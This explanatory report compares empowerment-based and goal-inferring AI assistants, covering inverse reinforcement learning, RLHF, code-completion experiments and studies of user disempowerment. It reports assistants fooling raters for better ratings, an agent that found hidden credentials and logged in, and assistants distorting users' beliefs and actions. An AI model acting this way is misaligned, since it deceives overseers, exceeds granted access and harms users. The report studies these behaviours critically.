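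A robot can raise its score by helping people or by coming to believe that they are already capable. If its model wrongly predicts that the person in the corridor can force a locked door, the robot has no reason to open it. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and think the model of human behaviour is particularly vulnerable to it. The danger is greatest if training the world model also rewards high power scores. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole system, including the training of the world model and the choice of goals.

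### Between the two approaches

Heitzig and Potham propose a middle ground with assistance games. The robot would start without any view of the person's goals, learn from their behaviour, and weight each goal by how probable it seems:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g w(g) × C_g(s)^ζ

With equal weights, the robot ranks states as before, but with all the weight on one goal, it maximises the person's chance of reaching that goal, as an assistant that knew what they wanted would. The designer could move the robot between these extremes by changing how quickly it learns and forgets the weights.

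In the corridor, suppose the robot can either give the person an 80% chance of reaching whichever room they want, or open only the left door, which makes the left room certain and the right one impossible. With ζ = 2, preparing both rooms scores 0.8² = 0.64, and opening only the left door scores the weight given to the left room. The robot therefore prepares both until it is 64% sure that the person wants the left room. An ordinary goal-inferring assistant, which maximises the person's expected chance of success, would wait until it was 80% sure. The hybrid commits to its guess sooner because squaring the chances of success favours certainty.

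The 2026 paper also describes a way to combine the approaches without mixing the scores. The robot would infer a person's goal and help with it, for instance through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. But it could take only actions that it expected to leave people with at least as much long-term power as they would have if their present power stayed constant. It could open the left door for someone it believed was going there, but not if that permanently blocked the right one. Heitzig and Potham warn that such rules may sometimes leave the robot with no permitted action.

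## When does inferring the goal pay, and when does it mislead?

Heitzig and Potham's hybrid weights each goal by how probable it seems, and the robot must infer those probabilities from the person's behaviour. Ng and Russell showed that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Later work has established how many, and which extra assumptions reduce the number.

### Many rewards, one way of walking

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume the observer knows how the world works, how the person discounts the future, how noisily they choose, and the exact probability of each action in each state. Even then, the observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour.

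Behaviour does not fully determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

Take a person in the corridor who goes left 73% of the time and then stays in the room they enter. With a discount factor of 0.9, both of these rewards explain it:

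| | Wants the room | Likes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for walking left | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for walking right | 0 | 0 |
| Reward per step in the left room | 0.11 | 0 |
| Reward per step in the right room | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the left | 73% | 73% |

The two columns match because 0.11 per step, discounted from the next step onwards, adds up to 1. A robot that only has to predict which way the person will go can use either column. But if it carries the person to the left room, it helps someone who wants to be there and deprives someone who enjoys only the walk.

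Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds for the standard models of behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless while the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but nobody can guarantee that the reward carries over to a new environment. This is a particular problem for assistants, because helping someone usually means changing what their actions lead to.

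Behavior in a changed environment also provides evidence. If the left-hand passage now led to the right-hand room, the person who wants the left room would go right 73% of the time, and the person who likes the walk would still go left. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, determines the reward up to a constant.

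A person's goals are harder to infer if the person never makes mistakes. Identifiability results like those above rely on noise in the person's choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that someone who always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. A robot needs to know that difference to decide whether a second door is worth the trouble.

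Recent work has not removed the ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one of the rewards that fit the observed behavior and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data, but the person's real reward may still be a different one.

### Wants and mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

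Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person who walks left might be any of these:

- someone who walks left whatever the reward is, and wants nothing;
- a perfect chooser who wants exactly what they do at every moment;
- a perfectly bad chooser who always does the opposite of what they want.

An observer cannot tell the three apart with more observation, because they predict the same steps in every environment. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that a perfect optimiser looks the same as a perfect anti-optimiser with the opposite reward, unless the observer makes another assumption.

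Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. The three strange accounts above need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account needs much more detail, for instance how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

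The sign flip follows for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but the claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and that these judgments often agree. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them would be enough to infer what someone wants.

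Their result shows that we cannot infer human values from behaviour without such assumptions. It matters much less for the robot in the corridor, which only has to assume that people usually enter the room they want. An assistant that maximises capacity avoids the problem altogether, but one that maximises capability needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Nobody can learn that model from behaviour without knowing which goal the person had at the time.

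### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

In practice, researchers assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann model, and the assumed planner is always somewhat wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives this as a main reason to avoid reward inference, on the grounds that small errors in a reward can make the assistance catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate's results support the worry. They found that even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a person is indifferent between a prize now and a bigger one in ten steps. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later prize is worth 2.9 times as much as the immediate one. If the person's real discount factor is 0.8, the correct ratio is 9.3.

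Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that, in the worst case, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the robot's model of that person can lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. But the proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, and real people's deviations are unlikely to line up that way.

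If the person's behaviour changes smoothly enough with their reward (*strong log-concavity*), the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the robot's model of the person. Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and with a model trained on 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the pad. The robot's estimate of the reward improved steadily as its model moved closer to how they really played.

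The Lunar Lander test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate also object that the analysis assumes only one reward fits the data best, and that it measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be small for very different rewards. They add that nobody knows how often the smoothness condition holds.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because an error that grows linearly can still grow fast. When a person misjudges how the world responds, Hong and colleagues bound the gap between the person and the model by that misjudgement times 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². With four actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800, so a misjudgement of 0.01 allows a gap of 8 nats. But a model that gave all four actions equal odds would be only 1.39 nats from a person who always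 took the same one. The bound therefore guarantees little here, even where the real errors are small.

Wrong assumptions about a person's irrationality mislead the robot more than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew what kind of irrationality it was watching with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further off. The robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

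The error is more serious in two other cases. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages buys the flashy one, and the robot wrongly infers that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and moves towards the opposite of what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than no assistant.

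### Learning while helping

These results mostly concern a robot that watches first and helps afterwards. An assistant that acts alongside the person can arrange to see more.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis turned this into a theorem. If the helper can reshape the environment however it likes, and the person always responds optimally, then there is a single layout in which the person's behaviour reveals the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Kleine Büning and colleagues tested a more modest version in a 7 × 7 maze. The person steered a cart towards three hidden rewards, and the helper, which did not know where they were, could unlock two doors at a time. After a few rounds with different layouts, the helper did much better than one that had learned from a single layout. It also learned more from watching the person in a new maze than from watching them again in the old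 one.

The simulated person was either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and the helper was given the correct model. A person who always did the opposite of what they wanted would mislead the helper in every maze. Interaction therefore narrows the set of possible rewards, but the helper still needs a normative assumption about how the person's behavior relates to what they want.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah and colleagues, makes the wider case for learning and acting at the same time, which Shah explained in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. In *reward learning*, one part of the system estimates what the person wants and another part acts on that estimate. In *assistance*, a single planner does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn.

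Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three need the same crust. So it makes the crust, asks her when she gets home, and adds the filling. Suppose the crust and the filling take one step each, Alice is home after the first step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Guessing the filling is worth 0.27, waiting to ask before starting is worth 0.73, and making the crust first is worth 0.81.

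The robot makes the crust because it is trying to give Alice the pie she wants, though this looks like what an assistant that keeps options open would do. Shah describes two more advantages. The robot asks only questions that could change its plans, whereas one that must first learn everything about Alice's preferences might ask where she would like to hide if Martians landed. It can also learn from watching her bake a cake and start helping with that same cake. All three advantages disappear if the robot may only ask during one phase and only act during the next, because assistance is then equivalent to reward learning. The argument describes what an ideal planner would do and leaves open how to build one.

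### Two rooms, worked both ways

A calculation made for this report compares the two approaches. A person in a corridor is equally likely to want either of two rooms. Reaching the wanted room is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The robot can open one door without penalty, or both for a penalty of 0.2. Before choosing, it sees the person take two steps, each with a 70% chance of being towards the wanted room.

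Opening both doors is worth 0.8, and opening one is worth the probability the robot assigns to the person wanting that door. So the robot opens both unless it assigns a probability above 0.8 to one of them. After one step, the probability for the likelier door is 0.70, and the robot opens both. After two steps in the same direction, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845, and the robot opens only that door. If the two steps are in different directions, the probability returns to 0.5 and the robot opens both.

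Now suppose the robot's model is backwards, and the steps mislead 70% of the time, perhaps because people swing wide before they turn. The robot still opens a single door as often and as confidently as before, but that door is right only 15.5% of the time.

| Assistant | What it opens | Value if steps point to the room | Value if steps mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | The right door | 1.00 | 1.00 |
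| Infers the goal | One door if the steps agree, otherwise both | 0.826 | 0.426 |
| Maximises capacity | Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maximises effective empowerment | One or both, with no preference | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

Maximising capacity always means opening both doors, because the person can then end up in three places instead of two, which raises capacity from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Capacity doesn't depend on the number of steps or the penalty for opening a door. If opening the second door reduced the reward by 0.6, the robot would still open it and leave the person with 0.4, whereas picking one door at random would have given them 0.5 on average.

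Effective empowerment is a worse guide here than either. Suppose half of the people want each room, and those who find their room locked stay in the corridor. With both doors open, half go left and half go right, which is 1 bit. With only the left door open, half go left and half stay put, which is also 1 bit. Effective empowerment is therefore the same whether everyone or only half of them can enter the room they want. If 90% of people wanted the left room, it would be 0.47 bits with both doors open, with only the left one open, or with only the right one open, even though only 10% want the right room.

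The tie depends on how people react to a locked door. If they go into the open room instead, opening only one door gives 0 bits, and the robot prefers to open both. So this measure also depends on a model of what people do when the assistant fails them.

The inferring robot averages 0.026 more than it would by opening both doors if its model is correct, and 0.374 less if the model is reversed. If the actual probability that the steps point to the wanted room is a, the robot averages 1.6a − 0.6a². This exceeds the 0.8 average from opening both doors only when a is above two-thirds, so a robot that believes a is 70% has very little room for error.

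A careful robot could allow for this by assigning a probability q to its model being the right way round. If it expects the steps to mislead otherwise, it should open a single door only when q is at least 93.5%. Below that, it should keep both doors open, as the capacity robot would. The robot in the table was misled because it was certain about the person, not because it tried to infer a goal.

Watching more steps would never raise q, because both models predict exactly the same pattern of steps if people want each room equally often. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The robot can learn only by also seeing which room people go into and assuming that they wanted that one. On that assumption, a robot that starts at q = 50% passes 93.5% once the steps that matched the room outnumber those that didn't by four.

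### What tips the balance

**The penalty for keeping options open.** After observing two steps, a robot that relies on its model always opens both doors if the penalty for opening the second is below 0.155, because even two steps that agree leave a 0.155 chance of being wrong about the goal. Inferring the goal therefore adds nothing when the penalty is that low. When the penalty is above 0.3, the robot opens only one door after a single step.

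Inferring the goal is safest where a wrong guess wastes only a little time, as with a suggestion that the person can ignore. Suppose a robot that opens the wrong door can notice the person waiting and open the other, so that the person still gets half the value. Acting on a correct model then gains 0.071 over opening both doors and acting on a reversed one loses 0.129, so the robot needs to be only 64.5% sure of its model instead of 93.5%. If opening the wrong door did harm worth −1, the robot would need a belief of 90% before opening just one, and it could never reach that in two steps.

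Having more candidate goals can make inferring the goal either more or less useful. With ten rooms along the corridor, five on each side, and a penalty of 0.05 for each door opened after the first, opening all ten is worth 0.55. After the person takes two steps to the left, the robot is 84.5% sure of the side but can't tell which of the five rooms the person wants, so opening a single door is worth only 0.17. The best plan is to open the five doors on the left, which is worth 0.645. After only one step to the left, the best plan would be to open all ten.

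The same rule gives all these answers. The robot should open a door if the probability that the person wants it, times its value to them, exceeds the penalty for opening it. *AssistanceZero* applied a version of this rule to its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses by judging each block separately. A robot that maximises capacity ignores the probability and the penalty, which does little harm when there are few doors and the penalties are small. But with ten doors and a penalty of 0.2 for each after the first, opening them all would incur a total penalty of 1.8 for something worth 1.

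The rule fails if the list of rooms omits the one the person wants, as happened in one of Du and colleagues' tests. Adding rooms to the list helps, but each one also makes the existing evidence less decisive.

**The accuracy of the human model** matters most, because the designer can check the other three quantities by timing how long a door takes to open, counting the rooms and seeing whether a door locks behind people. The robot has to assume that people's steps point where they want to go, or learn whether they do from cases where someone can tell what the person wanted. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend evaluating learned rewards carefully, adding other kinds of evidence, and considering methods that act cautiously in case the reward is wrong. In the corridor, acting cautiously means accepting the 0.2 penalty for the second door until the robot has seen where people go.

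## How do the two approaches carry over to language-model assistants?

Companies usually build language-model assistants in three stages. A network first learns to predict the text in a very large collection (pretraining), then learns to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second network called a *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

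RLHF infers values, because its preference model is an estimate of θ. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes RLHF as a special case of an assistance game in which the person's actions serve only to inform the assistant about the reward. The person only rates replies, and the assistant then acts on the finished estimate. Shah pointed out that assistance has no advantage over reward learning in this arrangement.

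Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customer records. Of the people who send this request, 60% want them sorted by date and 40% by name. The right function is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking which order the user wants delays the function by one step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Over the whole conversation, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing "by date" is worth 0.6. But as *AssistanceZero* points out, the conversations that raters compare in RLHF differ only in the last message. A rater who wants the records sorted by date will probably prefer the finished function to the question. The guess then wins 60% of the comparisons, so the assistant learns to guess.

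Ratings also depend on what the rater believes about a reply, so an assistant can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, which removes this incentive.

*AssistanceZero* ends with an outline of how to train a language model in such a game. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. θ would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user would never notice.

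Nobody has built the whole system, but there is some support for the idea. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes CollabLLM, whose training rewards cover whole simulated conversations. The trained model more readily asked users to clarify their requests and did better on tasks. But the outline depends on having a description to judge against, so it suits a request for a sorting function better than a question about whether to leave a partner.

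### Completing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* takes the other approach, for assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Its method, Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs. It has no ratings, no record of which suggestions people accepted, and no description of what each program was for. Training takes four steps:

1. Take a program from the collection and cut it at a random point.
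2. Have a language model calculate how likely the rest of the program is, one token at a time, given only the text before the cut. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
3. Keep the longest continuation whose cumulative likelihood is above 2^−η, where η is a threshold that the designer sets.
4. Fine-tune the assistant to produce exactly that continuation and then stop.

The likelihoods come from the assistant model itself before any fine-tuning. The researchers assume that the programmer would have accepted the continuation because the programmer wrote it.

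Here is an invented example, in which the cut falls after `for i in range(`:

| Next token | Probability | Cumulative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| `)` | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| `total` | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| `+=` | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| `a` | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| new line | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| `print` | 0.40 | 0.04 |

With η = 0.32, the likelihood has to stay above 80%, so the assistant learns to finish the first line and leave the body of the loop to the programmer, who has to decide what it should do. With η = 4, the limit is 6.25%, which allows one choice among fifteen equally likely options. The assistant then also learns to write the body, although the model gave the body's first token a probability of only 30%. The researchers used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones, so the two studies tested rather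 different assistants.

### Is it empowerment?

The argument for the threshold uses only the first term of effective empowerment's discounted sum, which is the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text. As with ESR's reward, this information can't exceed the entropy of the action, which here is the next token. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer has little influence by writing it and loses little if the assistant writes it instead. The method estimates the entropy as −log₂ of the probability that the language model gave to the token the programmer actually wrote.

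On average, this estimate is never too low. A model that predicts the programmer badly gives their code a lower log-probability on average than an accurate model would, which only raises the estimate. This guarantee holds only for an average over code by the people the assistant will help, and the estimate for a single program can be too low. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but nine times in ten the estimate is 0.15 bits. That is well under the threshold of 0.32, so the assistant learns to make the choice for them.

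The entropy limit also implies only that a predictable token has little influence, not that an unpredictable one has a lot. In the paper's own model, the state is the whole program and the programmer can only add to it. The later text therefore always contains the token, so the token's influence exactly equals its entropy. This brings back the switchboard problem with variable names in place of switches. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `total`, `sum_` or `acc`, the choice counts as 1.58 bits of influence, although the program does the same thing in each case.

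The assistant doesn't always stop at a decision, either. In a stretch where every token has a probability of 99%, the combined probability falls below 80% after 22 tokens, so the assistant stops even though the next token is as predictable as the last. Unlike ESR, the method doesn't measure how much influence the programmer has after a suggestion. Its training signal depends only on how predictable the suggested text was.

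A simpler argument gives the same rule. Suppose a correct suggestion benefits the programmer by v, and a wrong one harms them by c because they have to read and delete it. Suggesting is worthwhile if the probability of being right is above c / (v + c). A threshold of 80% is right for a programmer if a wrong suggestion does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, and 6.25% is right if it does a fifteenth as much. The robot in the corridor with many doors followed the same rule, opening a door if the expected benefit exceeded the penalty.

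On this reading, Empower belongs with the methods that infer what people want. A language model that predicts the next line from the code so far has to account for what the programmer is probably trying to build, even though it never outputs a goal. The first imitation assistant in *AssistanceZero*, which barely helped its simulated builder, worked on the same principle. Completing predictable text is sensible for an assistant, but the empowerment argument adds little reason to do it.

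### A simulated programmer

The first test used Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, as the programmer. The assistant was trained on 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, each with one solution attempted by Gemma, so it learned from code by the same programmer it would later assist. The researchers did not remove the wrong solutions.

In the test, Gemma read a contest problem and the assistant did not. The assistant suggested some code, and Gemma accepted it, rejected it or declared the program finished. If the program wasn't finished, Gemma then added up to 10 tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The 554 problems came from a recent release of LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. A program counted as a success only if it passed every test:

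| Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The researchers also discounted each success by the effort it took, multiplying its score by 0.999 once for every ten tokens the programmer read and once for every two they wrote. A correct program that took 400 tokens of reading and 200 of writing would score 0.87. Empower was ahead on this measure too.

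The paper's abstract gives the average improvement over a fine-tuned baseline as 192%, but the table doesn't support this number. The improvements over the 20-token baseline are 151%, 107% and 93%, an average of 117%. The closest figure in the paper is 191%, for Llama-3.1-8B assisting a different simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B. In that pairing, fine-tuning on fixed lengths lowered the assistant's score from 17.0% to 9.7%, and Empower's 28.2% was a 66% improvement over the version without fine-tuning. With the same programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, Empower scored 21.8%, which is within the margin of error of the 19.8% scored by an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, leaves out the 192%.

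Even a gain of 117% is large, but the set-up favours an assistant that stops early. The simulated programmer, unlike a real one, could not change code once it was in the program, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the whole attempt. The results also include no score for Gemma working alone, so some of the other assistants may have done more harm than good.

### Eighteen programmers

The researchers then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Everyone first spent 25 minutes without an assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower at η = 4, and the other was not fine-tuned and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

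| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is significant (one-sided p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance is not (p = 0.24). The other rows give the paper's remaining headline figures, which are 38% fewer suggestions, a 31% higher acceptance rate and 26% less deletion of accepted text. The paper reports p = 0.0002 for acceptance. Treating each of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as a separate observation gives about the same p-value, but it overstates the evidence because only 18 people made the decisions.

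People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. Multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions. The deletion figures need adjusting for length, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant.

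The study does show that most people preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. It can't separate the effect of the empowerment rule from the effect of shorter, rarer suggestions, because it had no third assistant whose suggestions were as short and rare for some other reason. It also has no results on whether people finished sooner or wrote programs that passed more tests, as we would expect if their ability had increased.

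### Assistants that work for longer

By late 2026, both these models and the setting are old. An autocomplete assistant writes a line or two and the programmer checks it at once, whereas current assistants take on a whole task, use tools and may work through many steps before the person looks at the result. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested only contest programming problems and leaves other programming to later work. The researchers expect the idea to extend to agents that take an action whenever the person would predictably have taken it.

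It isn't obvious how to apply the method to agents that work on long tasks. Its cumulative likelihood falls with every token, so a long enough piece of work always crosses the threshold, even if it contains no decisions. An agent would need a measure that ignores wording and counts only choices the person cares about, such as which database to use. Identifying those choices requires some knowledge of what people value. There appears to be no published test of an agent trained to increase a person's influence over long tasks.

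Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft argue for the opposite approach. They observe that agents drift from the original objective in long interactions, and that users have to keep explaining what they want. They propose that software should store a person's goals explicitly, in a network that links small tasks to larger purposes, and keep that network up to date. The system would infer some goals from the person's work, and the person would state others. Inferred goals would be marked as provisional until the person endorsed them.

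This resembles an assistance game, but it drops the assumptions that θ is fixed and that the person knows it. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people left out objectives they later recognised as important, and a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant, better-worded goals from an AI. If that is right, an assistant that infers a goal correctly may still do less good than one that helps the person state it. The paper is a proposal and includes no experiment of its own.

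### Measuring an agent's own influence

The closest thing to a test on longer tasks is *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which measures the agent's influence rather than the user's. The paper, whose correlations with task performance were described earlier, adapts the contrastive method to text, where the same situation can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state, but a program that counts states would treat them as two. Its method, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and then compares true and mismatched futures as ESR does.

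On small puzzles where the agent's true influence is known, direct counting of reworded descriptions was wrong by 0.30 bits in a grid world and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA was wrong by 0.05 and 0.13 bits. Without written reasoning before each move, the agent's influence in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

In another experiment, the agent had to manage an online shop but was not logged in, and the username and password were on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The researchers suggest using jumps in the score to notice when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every such event in advance.

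True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure is an estimation error. EELMA trains without the second of ESR's contrastive terms, which keeps an arbitrary component out of the scores, so part of a jump could come from that component. The measure also doesn't show who benefits from the access. An assistant's own measured influence would rise whether it logged in on the user's behalf or locked the user out.

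### Six behaviours, 3,000 questions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants for six behaviours that should support human agency, defined as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 questions that a user might ask. A program kept the 2,000 that GPT-4.1 rated best and picked 500 that differed from one another. Another model, o3, then marked each reply out of 10, taking off points for listed faults. For example, a reply lost 4 points if it asked a clarifying question but not about the most important missing information.

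| Behaviour | Average over all models |
|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% |
| Avoids manipulating the user's values | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% |
| Defers important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% |

The first row is relevant to the claim that RLHF discourages questions. Of the 25 models, 12 older ones scored under 10%, meaning they almost never asked. But the newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Whatever developers changed, they got assistants that ask questions without having to solve an assistance game.

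Newer models did not always score better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, such as not agreeing to be the user's partner or financial adviser, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst for avoiding value manipulation. In the value-manipulation tests, the simulated user cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A good reply helped the user follow the odd value. An assistant that infers goals has the same weakness if its prior comes from typical people, because it needs a lot of evidence to infer that a user would give up money for a palindrome.

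To check o3's marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's marks scored 0.58 against the average human mark, while individual people's marks scored 0.32 against the average of the others. People evidently differ considerably about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train on the scores. Every test is a single question and reply, so the results don't cover long conversations.

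### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's real values, the study mostly measures the potential for each kind of disempowerment. An assistant that confirms a delusion could distort beliefs, one that declares a user's partner "toxic" could distort value judgements, and one that scripts a whole break-up could distort actions.

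One language model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. If assistants hold 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

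The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The coding study above therefore covered a subject where the rate was low.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In 0.018% the user had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message the assistant drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may not come back to tell the assistant. The ratings are also only roughly reliable. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that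 always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people giving feedback may also have changed, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

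In the same sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with each kind of disempowerment potential. Ratings were well below average when a user showed signs of regretting an action or a value judgement, but above average when a user had come to believe something false, since people can only mark down harm they notice. RLHF treats ratings as evidence about θ, and when users don't notice the harm, that evidence is predictably too favourable.

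Effective empowerment would detect some of these cases. If a user sends every drafted message unchanged, an observer could predict this from the draft, so the user's own choices carry almost no information about what follows, however much the messages change their life. A user with a delusion is harder to detect. Someone who files complaints, ends relationships and moves house because of a conspiracy that doesn't exist has a great deal of influence on the future, and measures of influence or capability don't account for whether the person's beliefs are true.

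Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the sets grew. The preference model did better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it did not consistently favour replies that left decisions to the user.

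## What happens to people the assistant is not serving?

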